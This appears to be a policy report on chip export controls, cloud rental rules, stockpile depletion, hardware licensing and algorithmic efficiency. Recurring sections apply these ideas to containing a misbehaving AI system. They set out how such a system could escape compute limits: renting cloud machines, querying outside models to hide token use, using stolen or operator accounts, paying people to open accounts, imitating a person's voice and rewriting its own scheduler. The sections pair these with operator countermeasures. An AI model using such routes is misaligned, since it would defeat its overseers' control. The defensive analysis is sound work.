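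Rentals also bring in revenue. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and much of the region's new capacity will serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. If the checks become too burdensome, foreign data centres might buy Chinese hardware instead. Tan takes this long-term risk seriously but notes that Chinese suppliers currently have a severe shortage of chips to export.

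Imposing cloud controls now also gives up some future leverage. Tan says Washington can use them only once and might want to save them for a more dangerous moment. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China, which makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, restricted exports of rare earths. But BIS will decide licences case by case, so it can still tighten the controls, or relax them in exchange for concessions.

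Some analysts doubt that individual rentals are large enough to matter. Tan reports that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips could adapt a leading model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. DePue's later, very rough estimate casts doubt on this, because it puts the average training run at only 2,400 Blackwell chips. Even if the real number is several times higher, a rental the size of Tencent's would be enough for a run.

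ChinaTalk's model suggests that, by the end of 2028, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by a little over a month in reaching a given level of compute for advanced training. Stopping roughly half would produce the six-month delay in the article's title. The result depends heavily on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. A delay in compute also doesn't necessarily delay capability by the same amount. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that its models are only six and a half months ahead.

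Early reports of an effect come from anonymous sources. Lin Feng, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, is late and that the rule could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot AI said that losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. The Zhipu delay is weak evidence so far, because the rule took effect in the month the model was due and existing providers have until February to get a licence. The delay may also have another cause, since American companies had begun to block Chinese developers from collecting the outputs of American models.

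### One AI system with a cloud account

An AI system limited to a fixed set of chips could get around the limit by renting more computing power, as Chinese developers did, and with much less effort. It needs only a network connection and a cloud account, its own or someone else's. Many companies run their AI on rented machines, and if the software there holds the credentials for starting more machines, the system may be able to use them.

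Querying another company's model is easier still. Suppose an operator limits a system to 100,000 tokens per task. The system could send an outside model a problem in 2,000 tokens and receive an answer in another 2,000. The operator would count only those 4,000 tokens, even if the outside model had used 10 million to work out the answer. The outside model might also be more capable than the system, or supply facts that the developer had filtered out of the system's training data. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 had found a service of this kind.

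Cost would do little to stop an AI system from renting computing power. Runs like those in AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 each and could easily go unnoticed on a company's cloud bill.

The November rule does almost nothing about this problem, which it was not meant to address. Its test is whether a customer has an owner in China or another listed country, and an American company whose system is misbehaving does not. A customer could also stay below the threshold while renting 94 eight-chip H100 servers, enough to run more than 22,000 workers like those in the earlier example.

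A general requirement that cloud providers identify their customers would help more. Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for one in an article that Chip Briefing reproduces in part. Providers would verify who uses their machines and report this to federal authorities. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed such checks, and BIS already uses a version of them. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, Chinese companies that buy H200-class chips must screen their users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

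For an AI system acting alone, the biggest obstacle would be opening a new account. It has no passport, company registration or bank account, so a provider that checked these properly would turn it away unless it could forge them. With these checks, a provider that noticed a sudden jump in use would also know whom to call, and investigators could later find out which machines the system had used.

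Identity checks are much less effective when the system uses an account that has already passed them. The system could use its operator's account or take over someone else's with a stolen password. It could also persuade or pay a person to open an account with real documents. A reseller can pass the checks and then rent capacity to others without asking who they are. Tan describes similar weaknesses in checks on Chinese companies, which can hide behind anonymous shell companies and disguise their location.

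Checks also work only if somebody acts on the results. According to Nie, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched through Chinese procurement documents.

Tan suggests auditing customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute. That works for large training runs, which are rare. Catching a single copy of a capable model would require a threshold of a few dozen chips, or only eight for a smaller model, and many university laboratories and start-ups rent that many. The provider would have to investigate thousands of ordinary customers to find one escaped system, and the system could still stay under the threshold by dividing its work among several providers. The threshold would also miss customers who only query an outside model, since they rent no chips.

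The operator of a contained system can set much tighter limits than a cloud provider could impose on all its customers. It can keep credentials and payment details off the system's machines and block connections to any service it has not approved. If an outside model's provider reports token use, the operator can count those tokens against the system's budget. It can also ask its cloud provider to cap the account's spending and to raise the cap only after a named person confirms by telephone. The system could not then raise the cap with the account's password alone, but it could if it were able to imitate that person's voice.

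## How long do stockpiles delay the effect?

A restriction stops new supplies but doesn't take away what somebody already holds. A company that can no longer buy or rent chips can keep running the ones in its own data centre. How long such a *stockpile* delays the restriction's effect depends on how fast it runs down and how much more work its owner learns to get out of it.

A *stock* is an amount held at one moment, and a *flow* is an amount that arrives or leaves over a period. Suppose a company starts the year with K chips, buys F more and loses a share d of the old ones to faults. At the end of the year it has K(1 − d) + F. A complete cut-off makes F zero, so after t years the company has

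K(t) = K₀(1 − d)ᵗ

where K₀ is the number of chips it held when supplies stopped.

This formula applies to working chips because they wear out slowly, but not to components that go into new products. A factory that holds S memory stacks and uses u a year runs out after S/u years, and production then stops unless it has another source.

### How fast chips fail

Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been

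d = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

The real loss was probably smaller, because many faults are temporary or repairable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of operation of a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Staff cleared many serious errors by resetting the chip or restarting the server, although one such recovery took 23 hours. The chips' memory also has spare rows that replace faulty ones. On average, a server was available 99.5% of the time. However, these chips carried a lighter load than Meta's, with even the busiest type averaging about 51% utilisation.

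Newer figures from Meta point to a loss of between 3% and 9% of chips a year. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Memory faults caused 22.9% of the interruptions and faulty processors 7.4%. If each server holds eight chips, these faults affect about 3% of chips a year. But the paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, which would mean about 9% a year if the mix of causes is the same. The gap would narrow if the servers held fewer than eight chips each.

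*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had a worse hardware failure rate, 2 to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Under normal conditions, most of that hardware presumably returns to service. A holder under restriction may be unable to send hardware to the vendor, in which case faults that are repairable today would become permanent.

| Loss of working chips | Left after one year | Left after five years | Time until half are gone |
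|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (low figure from Salpekar and colleagues) | 97% | 86% | 23 years |
| 9% a year (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 91% | 62% | 7 years |
| 2% a month (IBM's low figure, no repairs) | 78% | 30% | 3 years |
| 5% a month (IBM's high figure, no repairs) | 54% | 5% | About 1 year |

These projections assume a constant failure rate. Machines may fail faster as they age, but an owner could make them last longer by running them less.

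Chip failures disable more servers when nobody can move working chips between them. If 9% of chips are lost each year and a model needs all eight chips in a server, only 47 of 100 servers could still run it after a year (0.91⁸ ≈ 47%). Technicians who moved working chips out of broken servers and into others could keep about 91 running. Software can route work away from a broken machine, and Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times in those 54 days, but software can't move a chip to another server. An operator can therefore make a cut-off system shrink faster by keeping technicians out of the machine room.

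As the stock of chips shrinks, the holder can run fewer copies of the model, and the last copy stops when too few chips remain to hold it. A holder with 100 chips and a model that needs 64 would reach that point in a little under five years if it lost 9% of its chips each year. With 1,000 chips, it would take about 29 years.

### Falling behind without getting weaker

A holder's computing strength depends on how many chips it has and how much its software gets out of each one. Multiplying the two gives *effective compute*.

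Suppose a company loses access to new chips, 9% of its chips fail each year, and its software becomes three times as efficient each year. After one year, its effective compute is 0.91 × 3, or about 2.7 times what it was. An unrestricted rival that started from the same position, expanded its chips fivefold and made the same software gains would have 5 × 3, or 15 times its original effective compute. The restricted company would then have less than a fifth of its rival's effective compute, but it could still do considerably more than on the day of the cut-off.

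| Effective compute (1 at the cut-off) | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rival | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |
| Cut-off holder with improving software | 2.7 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Cut-off holder with frozen software | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Nobody could sustain fivefold growth in chips for long, so the rival's later figures are extrapolations rather than forecasts. Gains in effective compute also don't translate into equal gains in capability. On AISI's cyber tasks, for instance, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so 2.7 times the compute would bring a much smaller improvement in results.

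The holder's position is still robust. Software needs to improve by only about 10% a year to make up for a 9% loss of chips. If software improved threefold each year, two thirds of the chips would have to fail annually to cancel the gain.

The operator of a contained deployment can avoid the growth by keeping the same model and the same programs around it. Only the loss of chips then remains. In the example, the system would still have three quarters of its effective compute after three years, and its answers would be as good as on the first day.

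The freeze has to include the program that schedules the model's work on the chips. Epoch AI cites a measurement in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one such program and 9,228 with another. That difference would make up for more than 16 years of chip failures at 9% a year. A system free to rewrite this program could therefore offset a large cut in its chips. A complete freeze would also block needed security fixes, but the operator can install those itself and check that each one leaves the system's speed unchanged.

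Attrition is too slow to use in an emergency. At 9% a year, a frozen system would take 24 years to shrink to a tenth of its original size. An operator can get the same reduction sooner by switching off nine tenths of the machines.

### What Chinese companies stored up

Chinese technology companies began stockpiling chips before American rules blocked the purchases. By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth from Nvidia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips, including 100,000 A800 GPUs*. About $1 billion of this, including some 100,000 A800s, was for delivery in 2023, and the rest was for 2024. The buyers feared that Washington would also ban the A800, which it did that October.

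Tencent's chip stockpile lasted longer than its president, Martin Lau, first said it would. In November 2023 he said that Tencent had been first to order the H800 and had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least another couple of generations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for a Couple of Generations*. KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations” despite US* reported that the company still had enough in May 2025 for "a few more generations". Tencent had added to the stockpile in the meantime by buying H20s.

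A company can make a stockpile last for its most important work by giving up other uses. At Tencent, the shortage affected customers before it affected the company's own models. *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (BusinessLIVE, 2023) quotes Lau's warning that the rules would eventually affect the company's cloud services. Two years later, Sun reported in TMTPost that Tencent had enough chips for internal use but was renting out fewer than customers wanted.

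Chinese companies rushed to buy again in early 2025, ordering at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months ahead of a possible ban, according to the news site The Information. That was almost as much as Nvidia had sold in China over the previous twelve months. The US government restricted the chips in April, and it is unclear how many of those ordered Nvidia had delivered by then.

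The largest known stockpile of components is of high-bandwidth memory. The American rules of 2022 and 2023 left most sales of it to China unrestricted, as *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains. Chinese customers provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024, according to a Reuters report cited in Shilov's *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China collected a total of 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million supplied directly by Samsung.

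Huawei judged that its share of the 13 million stacks would cover a year's production, according to industry sources in a CSIS report that TrendForce cites. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's use of the stacks, assuming that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million, and that one in five chips fails during packaging. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes eight stacks and the older 910B takes four. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks to make roughly 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in 2026. Smuggled memory may have been enough for another 150,000 chips, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

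Huawei also held processor *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. Patel and colleagues say it obtained more than 2.9 million of them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of the export controls. Epoch AI says that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of the wafers these dies are cut from through another company, Sophgo. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older foreign memory inside. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026.

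Running out of dies matters less to Huawei than running out of memory. While Huawei used up its TSMC dies, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC expanded production, and Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's output would no longer limit Huawei by the end of 2025. Chinese memory makers were much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that they will supply Huawei with enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips in 2026. A stockpile can prevent most of a restriction's effect if it lasts until a replacement is ready, as Huawei's stockpile of dies roughly did but its stockpile of memory did not.

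But running out of stockpiled memory has not caused the collapse in Huawei's chip production that some analysts expected. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million, partly because half of them use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory.

A factory can make chips for years with stockpiled chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC has stored a considerable amount of equipment, and that the memory maker CXMT bought several years' worth in 2024 because it expected to be put on an American blacklist. By September 2025, CXMT was still not on that list. The tools will work for as long as their owners can maintain them and find spare parts, so they have no run-out date like that of the memory.

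### Why notice makes a stock larger

When a government announces a ban in advance, buyers stockpile as much as they can before the deadline. The United States announced its memory controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of all it ever shipped there directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* gives the same figure for December and values the shipments at about $1.4 billion.

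Under Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share of the stacks and its packaging losses, those 7 million stacks were enough for 560,000 of its 910C chips, nearly as many as Huawei had made by the end of 2025. The 29-day notice period thus gave Huawei about a year's supply of memory for its best chip.

Sellers also have reasons to hurry. Samsung had struggled to sell its memory to Western chip designers, so Chinese customers were especially valuable to it. Japanese toolmakers charge extra for rush orders, and Patel and colleagues describe how American rules help them win such orders. The US government usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment controls and leaves their governments to write their own. Those governments often do so six months later, or never. Until they do, Chinese factories can order years' worth of tools from Japan, while American competitors cannot compete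 for the orders.

A rule that takes effect at once leaves less time to stockpile. The October 2023 rule was supposed to start after 30 days, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. Within about a week, the government told the company that the rule applied immediately. This put Chinese orders worth more than $5 billion at risk, according to *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023).

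Surprise works less well after the first few rules, because buyers start to expect the next one. The Chinese companies that ordered $16 billion worth of H20s did so because they thought a ban was possible. The press also reported memory hoarding months before the December 2024 announcement. A government that skips the notice period gives its allies less time to prepare matching rules, so buyers may have longer to stockpile from those countries.

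The operator of a contained system doesn't have to warn anyone outside its own staff about a coming cut, but it should keep its plans out of documents the system can read. A system that had read about the cut could start long jobs early or save copies of files it was due to lose.

### Models and data do not wear out

A stored model has a d of practically zero. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and copying it doesn't change its answers. Drives do fail, but the model's owner can cheaply keep copies on several of them, whereas a chip's owner can't back up a chip. If each of three drives has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 8,000.

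Advance notice also undermines restrictions on models much more than restrictions on hardware. Samsung needed a month and large factories to deliver 7 million memory stacks. If a developer announced that it would withdraw a 200-gigabyte open-weight model the next day, anyone with a one-gigabit connection could download it in about 27 minutes.

A stored model needs chips to run, so a stockpile of models is useful only while chips are available. A company that can no longer get new models but can still buy chips can run its old model for more users every year.

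Disconnecting a system from the internet also leaves its stored data in place, so the operator has to check what the system has already saved. Its disks may still hold a downloaded model, a collection of papers or a list of passwords.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Chip makers could limit how long a stockpile lasts by building chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their license. This would be a *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports, limits or licenses the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, calls this version offline licensing.

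In one possible design, an authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for a particular chip. The chip checks the signature against a matching key that its manufacturer built in, and then runs until the licence expires. The chip needs no network connection, because someone can bring the next licence on a memory stick.

If the authority stopped renewing chip licences, the chips would shut down far faster than they would through ordinary failures. With 90-day licences and evenly spread renewal dates, about 1.1% of the chips would shut down each day, half would be off after 45 days and all of them after 90. At a failure rate of 9% a year, it would take about seven years to lose half.

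With the throttle that Ma and Forzani tested in simulation, an attacker can keep the chip at full speed by blocking the signed command. Expiring licences prevent this because the chip stops if the renewal message doesn't arrive.

If a chip's licence permits a fixed number of operations, the owner can make it last by running the chip only for important work, so the licence itself becomes a small stockpile. A licence with an end date avoids this, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. The authority would also have to refuse to issue licences far in advance, or buyers would hoard licences instead of chips.

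Tampering is the most serious technical obstacle. The owner has the chip and may have years to study it, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could include governments. O'Gara and colleagues also want strong protection for owners' privacy and trade secrets. A licence could threaten both if the authority demanded to know what each chip was doing before renewing the licence. Chips and the networks between them vary so much that no single design would suit them all. Any design would also take a long time to reach the market.

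Millions of chips without this function are already in use. O'Gara and colleagues note that firmware updates could add some mechanisms to existing hardware by using its built-in security features. But a holder that expects to lose its licences has a strong reason to refuse the update. If only new chips had the function, about half of the old ones would still be running after seven years at an annual loss of 9%. Announcing the change would probably also start a rush for the last unlicensed chips, as the memory rule did.

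Licensing would give the authority a great deal of power. A mistake, or a dispute with a foreign government, could shut down hospitals and banks that depend on the same chips. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip in the world.

The operator of a contained system can get much of the benefit without special chips by making the system's permission to use its machines expire every evening unless a named employee renews it. If the staff are ill, locked out or unsure what is happening, the system stops. This works only if the system can't change the software that enforces the deadline, and a mechanism inside the chip would be harder for it to change.

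Neither arrangement would stop a copy of the AI system that had escaped to someone else's computers. A chip licence covers the machine, not the program running on it, so a copy that broke into a licensed data centre would run under the data centre owner's licence.

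## What can replace a missing input?

A company that runs short of chips can sometimes make up for the shortage in other ways. It might pay engineers to write more efficient software, join many weak chips together or train its model on another model's answers. Economists call this *substitution*, and the easier it is, the less a restriction achieves. Chips bought before a cut-off also keep working for years, which gives their owner plenty of time to find substitutes.

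### Measuring how well one input replaces another

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how readily a firm swaps one input for another when prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and a firm responds by using 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2. If σ is zero, the firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame.

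Economists often build σ into a formula for output, called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

output = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

For AI research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the research effort of people or AI systems, and a is the weight given to compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose the two weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and research effort rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

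output = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and

output = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30

| Research effort, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Extra research effort can raise output only up to a limit if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is 1 or more.

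This matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Suppose a developer can't buy more chips but has AI systems doing the work of 100 times its present staff. If σ is 0.5, its research output only doubles, and progress soon slows because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. If σ is 2, its output rises thirtyfold, and the resulting improvements could let the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if each software improvement could speed up the next in this way, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

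### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute in two ways, which gave opposite answers.

Their main calculation counts compute in arithmetic operations and gives a σ of 2.58. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so many more of them that wages became a smaller share of spending. Firms do this when they can easily replace the expensive input with the cheap one.

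The alternative is to count experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. But the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as firms do when they can't replace an input that has become more expensive. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero.

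The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn from it. If a small test reliably shows how a method will work in a large model, the first figure is the better guide, and clever people or AI systems can make up for missing chips. If researchers have to test methods at nearly full size, neither can. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

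Neither figure is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second calculation, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The assumed ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

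The high estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and a different method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but in the equal-weights example that ceiling would be about 325 times the starting output, too high to matter for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive.

### How fast does the same compute go further?

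The earlier example of a company cut off from new chips assumed that its software became three times as efficient each year. Researchers usually measure this *algorithmic efficiency* by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of how fast that amount falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as training a model to reason before it answers.

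*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale and arrives at about sixfold. The calculation needs to know how much capability comes from more compute alone. The paper gets this from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. If k is the capability gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and Δb is the yearly gain that compute doesn't explain, then

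yearly efficiency gain = exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers can reduce the training compute needed to match an existing capability. For each capability level, it fits a trend line to the models that set new records for least training compute. The median trend is a sixteenfold reduction per year, and a weighted average gives sixtyfold. The data cover 2023 to 2025 and include the later stages of training.

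*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if the compute needed for a training run falls threefold a year, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The table applies each of these rates to the same run to show how far apart they are.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 1,100 |
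| 6× | Best models' combined scores on many tests | 280 |
| 16× | Catching up with an existing capability, median | 39 |
| 60× | Catching up with an existing capability, weighted average | 3 |

The last row is a good reason not to extrapolate the sixtyfold rate very far. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can copy methods or learn from the leader's outputs. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind, which makes them look more efficient than they are. MIRI expects a gain of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

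Even the lower rates would quickly weaken a fixed limit on training. Scher and colleagues proposed banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer could match R1 within the limit about 15 months after its release, or about nine months after it at a sixfold rate.

None of these gains reach a contained system whose operator has frozen the model and the software around it.

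### Efficiency gains that need more compute

A ban on large training runs might also slow the efficiency gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gains of 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without those inventions and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same quality.

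Most of the inventions helped only a little, and helped small and large models about equally. The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

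Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trend to the larger training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| All the other inventions they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be as little as twentyfold. A developer that had every new method but stayed at that size would therefore have gained far less than the leading companies did. A developer short of chips might also drop good ideas, because an invention that helps only in large models looks unimpressive in a small test.

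However, the result depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 is for training runs at least tens of thousands of times larger than the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or any method invented after 2023. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than size does.

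Another reason for caution, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that past gains may understate what researchers could achieve under a cap. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers kept buying more chips. A developer with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Could AI systems keep improving AI on fixed chips?

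Cunningham and colleagues combine these questions in a model of *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more chips or people. Better AI has to increase research effort, research has to make training more efficient, and more efficient training has to produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three effects is greater than 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The available data suggest that a 1% increase in cumulative research effort raises efficiency by about 1%, and that efficiency has to rise about 2.7-fold to add 6.5 ECI points. If e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, the condition is

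1 × e × 6.5 > 1, or e > 0.15

So each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period, and ln 4 / 16 is about 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

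A test by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, suggests that running more AI agents as researchers has limited value for now. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors' improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

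*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a separate model that is more favourable to acceleration. It splits research into many tasks that can't easily replace one another (σ = 0.61). For research to accelerate, AI systems have to learn to do more of the tasks and also do each one with less compute. If they only become more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If they only learn more tasks, the fixed supply of chips is spread over more work, so each task gets less compute.

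Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of them and the main source of uncertainty. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not shortages of compute for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high for a developer under a strict chip limit.

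The operator of a contained system can break this loop more easily than a government can. A system that handles insurance claims doesn't improve AI unless someone gives it access to training software and spare chips. The danger is greatest at AI companies, where the most useful internal systems write training code. Capping the number of chips such a system runs on is not enough, because its work may make every other chip in the company more productive.

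### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Efficiency gains help everyone, so it is hard to say whether they defeat a restriction. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the *access effect*, in which an existing capability costs less to reproduce each year, from the *performance effect*, in which the same budget buys a better model each year. Both effects come from better methods and cheaper hardware.

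Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The lower cost opened the capability to almost anyone, which is called the access effect. But companies with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could use the improvements that lowered the cost to build a better model.

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and efficiency triples every year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level in a little over two years. By then the leader is also about ten times as efficient, so the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

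The lead shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a hundred times the compute gains almost nothing on that task. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the lead grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that followers with small budgets would then catch up more slowly, but still would eventually, as long as some progress remained public.

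Keeping a lead does not prevent a particular harm. If breaking into hospital computers takes a certain level of skill, efficiency gains let AI systems reach that level with less compute each year, however far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest using the time before a dangerous capability spreads to build defences against it. For example, the leading models could find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

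### Other chips

The most direct replacement for a missing chip is a chip from another supplier. In China that mainly means Huawei's Ascend series, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its production. Each Ascend 910C needs eight memory stacks, and a factory that has only seven can't make up for the missing one with more processor dies, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between dies and memory is close to zero for that design.

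Given time, engineers can design around a missing input. Huawei, for example, has fitted many of its chips with memory that is slower but more plentiful than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The replacement is imperfect because these chips are better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. The memory maker CXMT may ease the HBM shortage as it expands production in 2027 and 2028.

A buyer who can't get powerful chips can also use many weaker ones, as Tencent did when it trained Hunyuan-Large on Nvidia's H20s. An H100 is rated for about 6.7 times as much arithmetic as an H20, so replacing 2,000 H100s would take about 13,300 H20s, along with more servers and cables. If each H20 failed as often as an H100, failures would interrupt the training run about 6.7 times as often.

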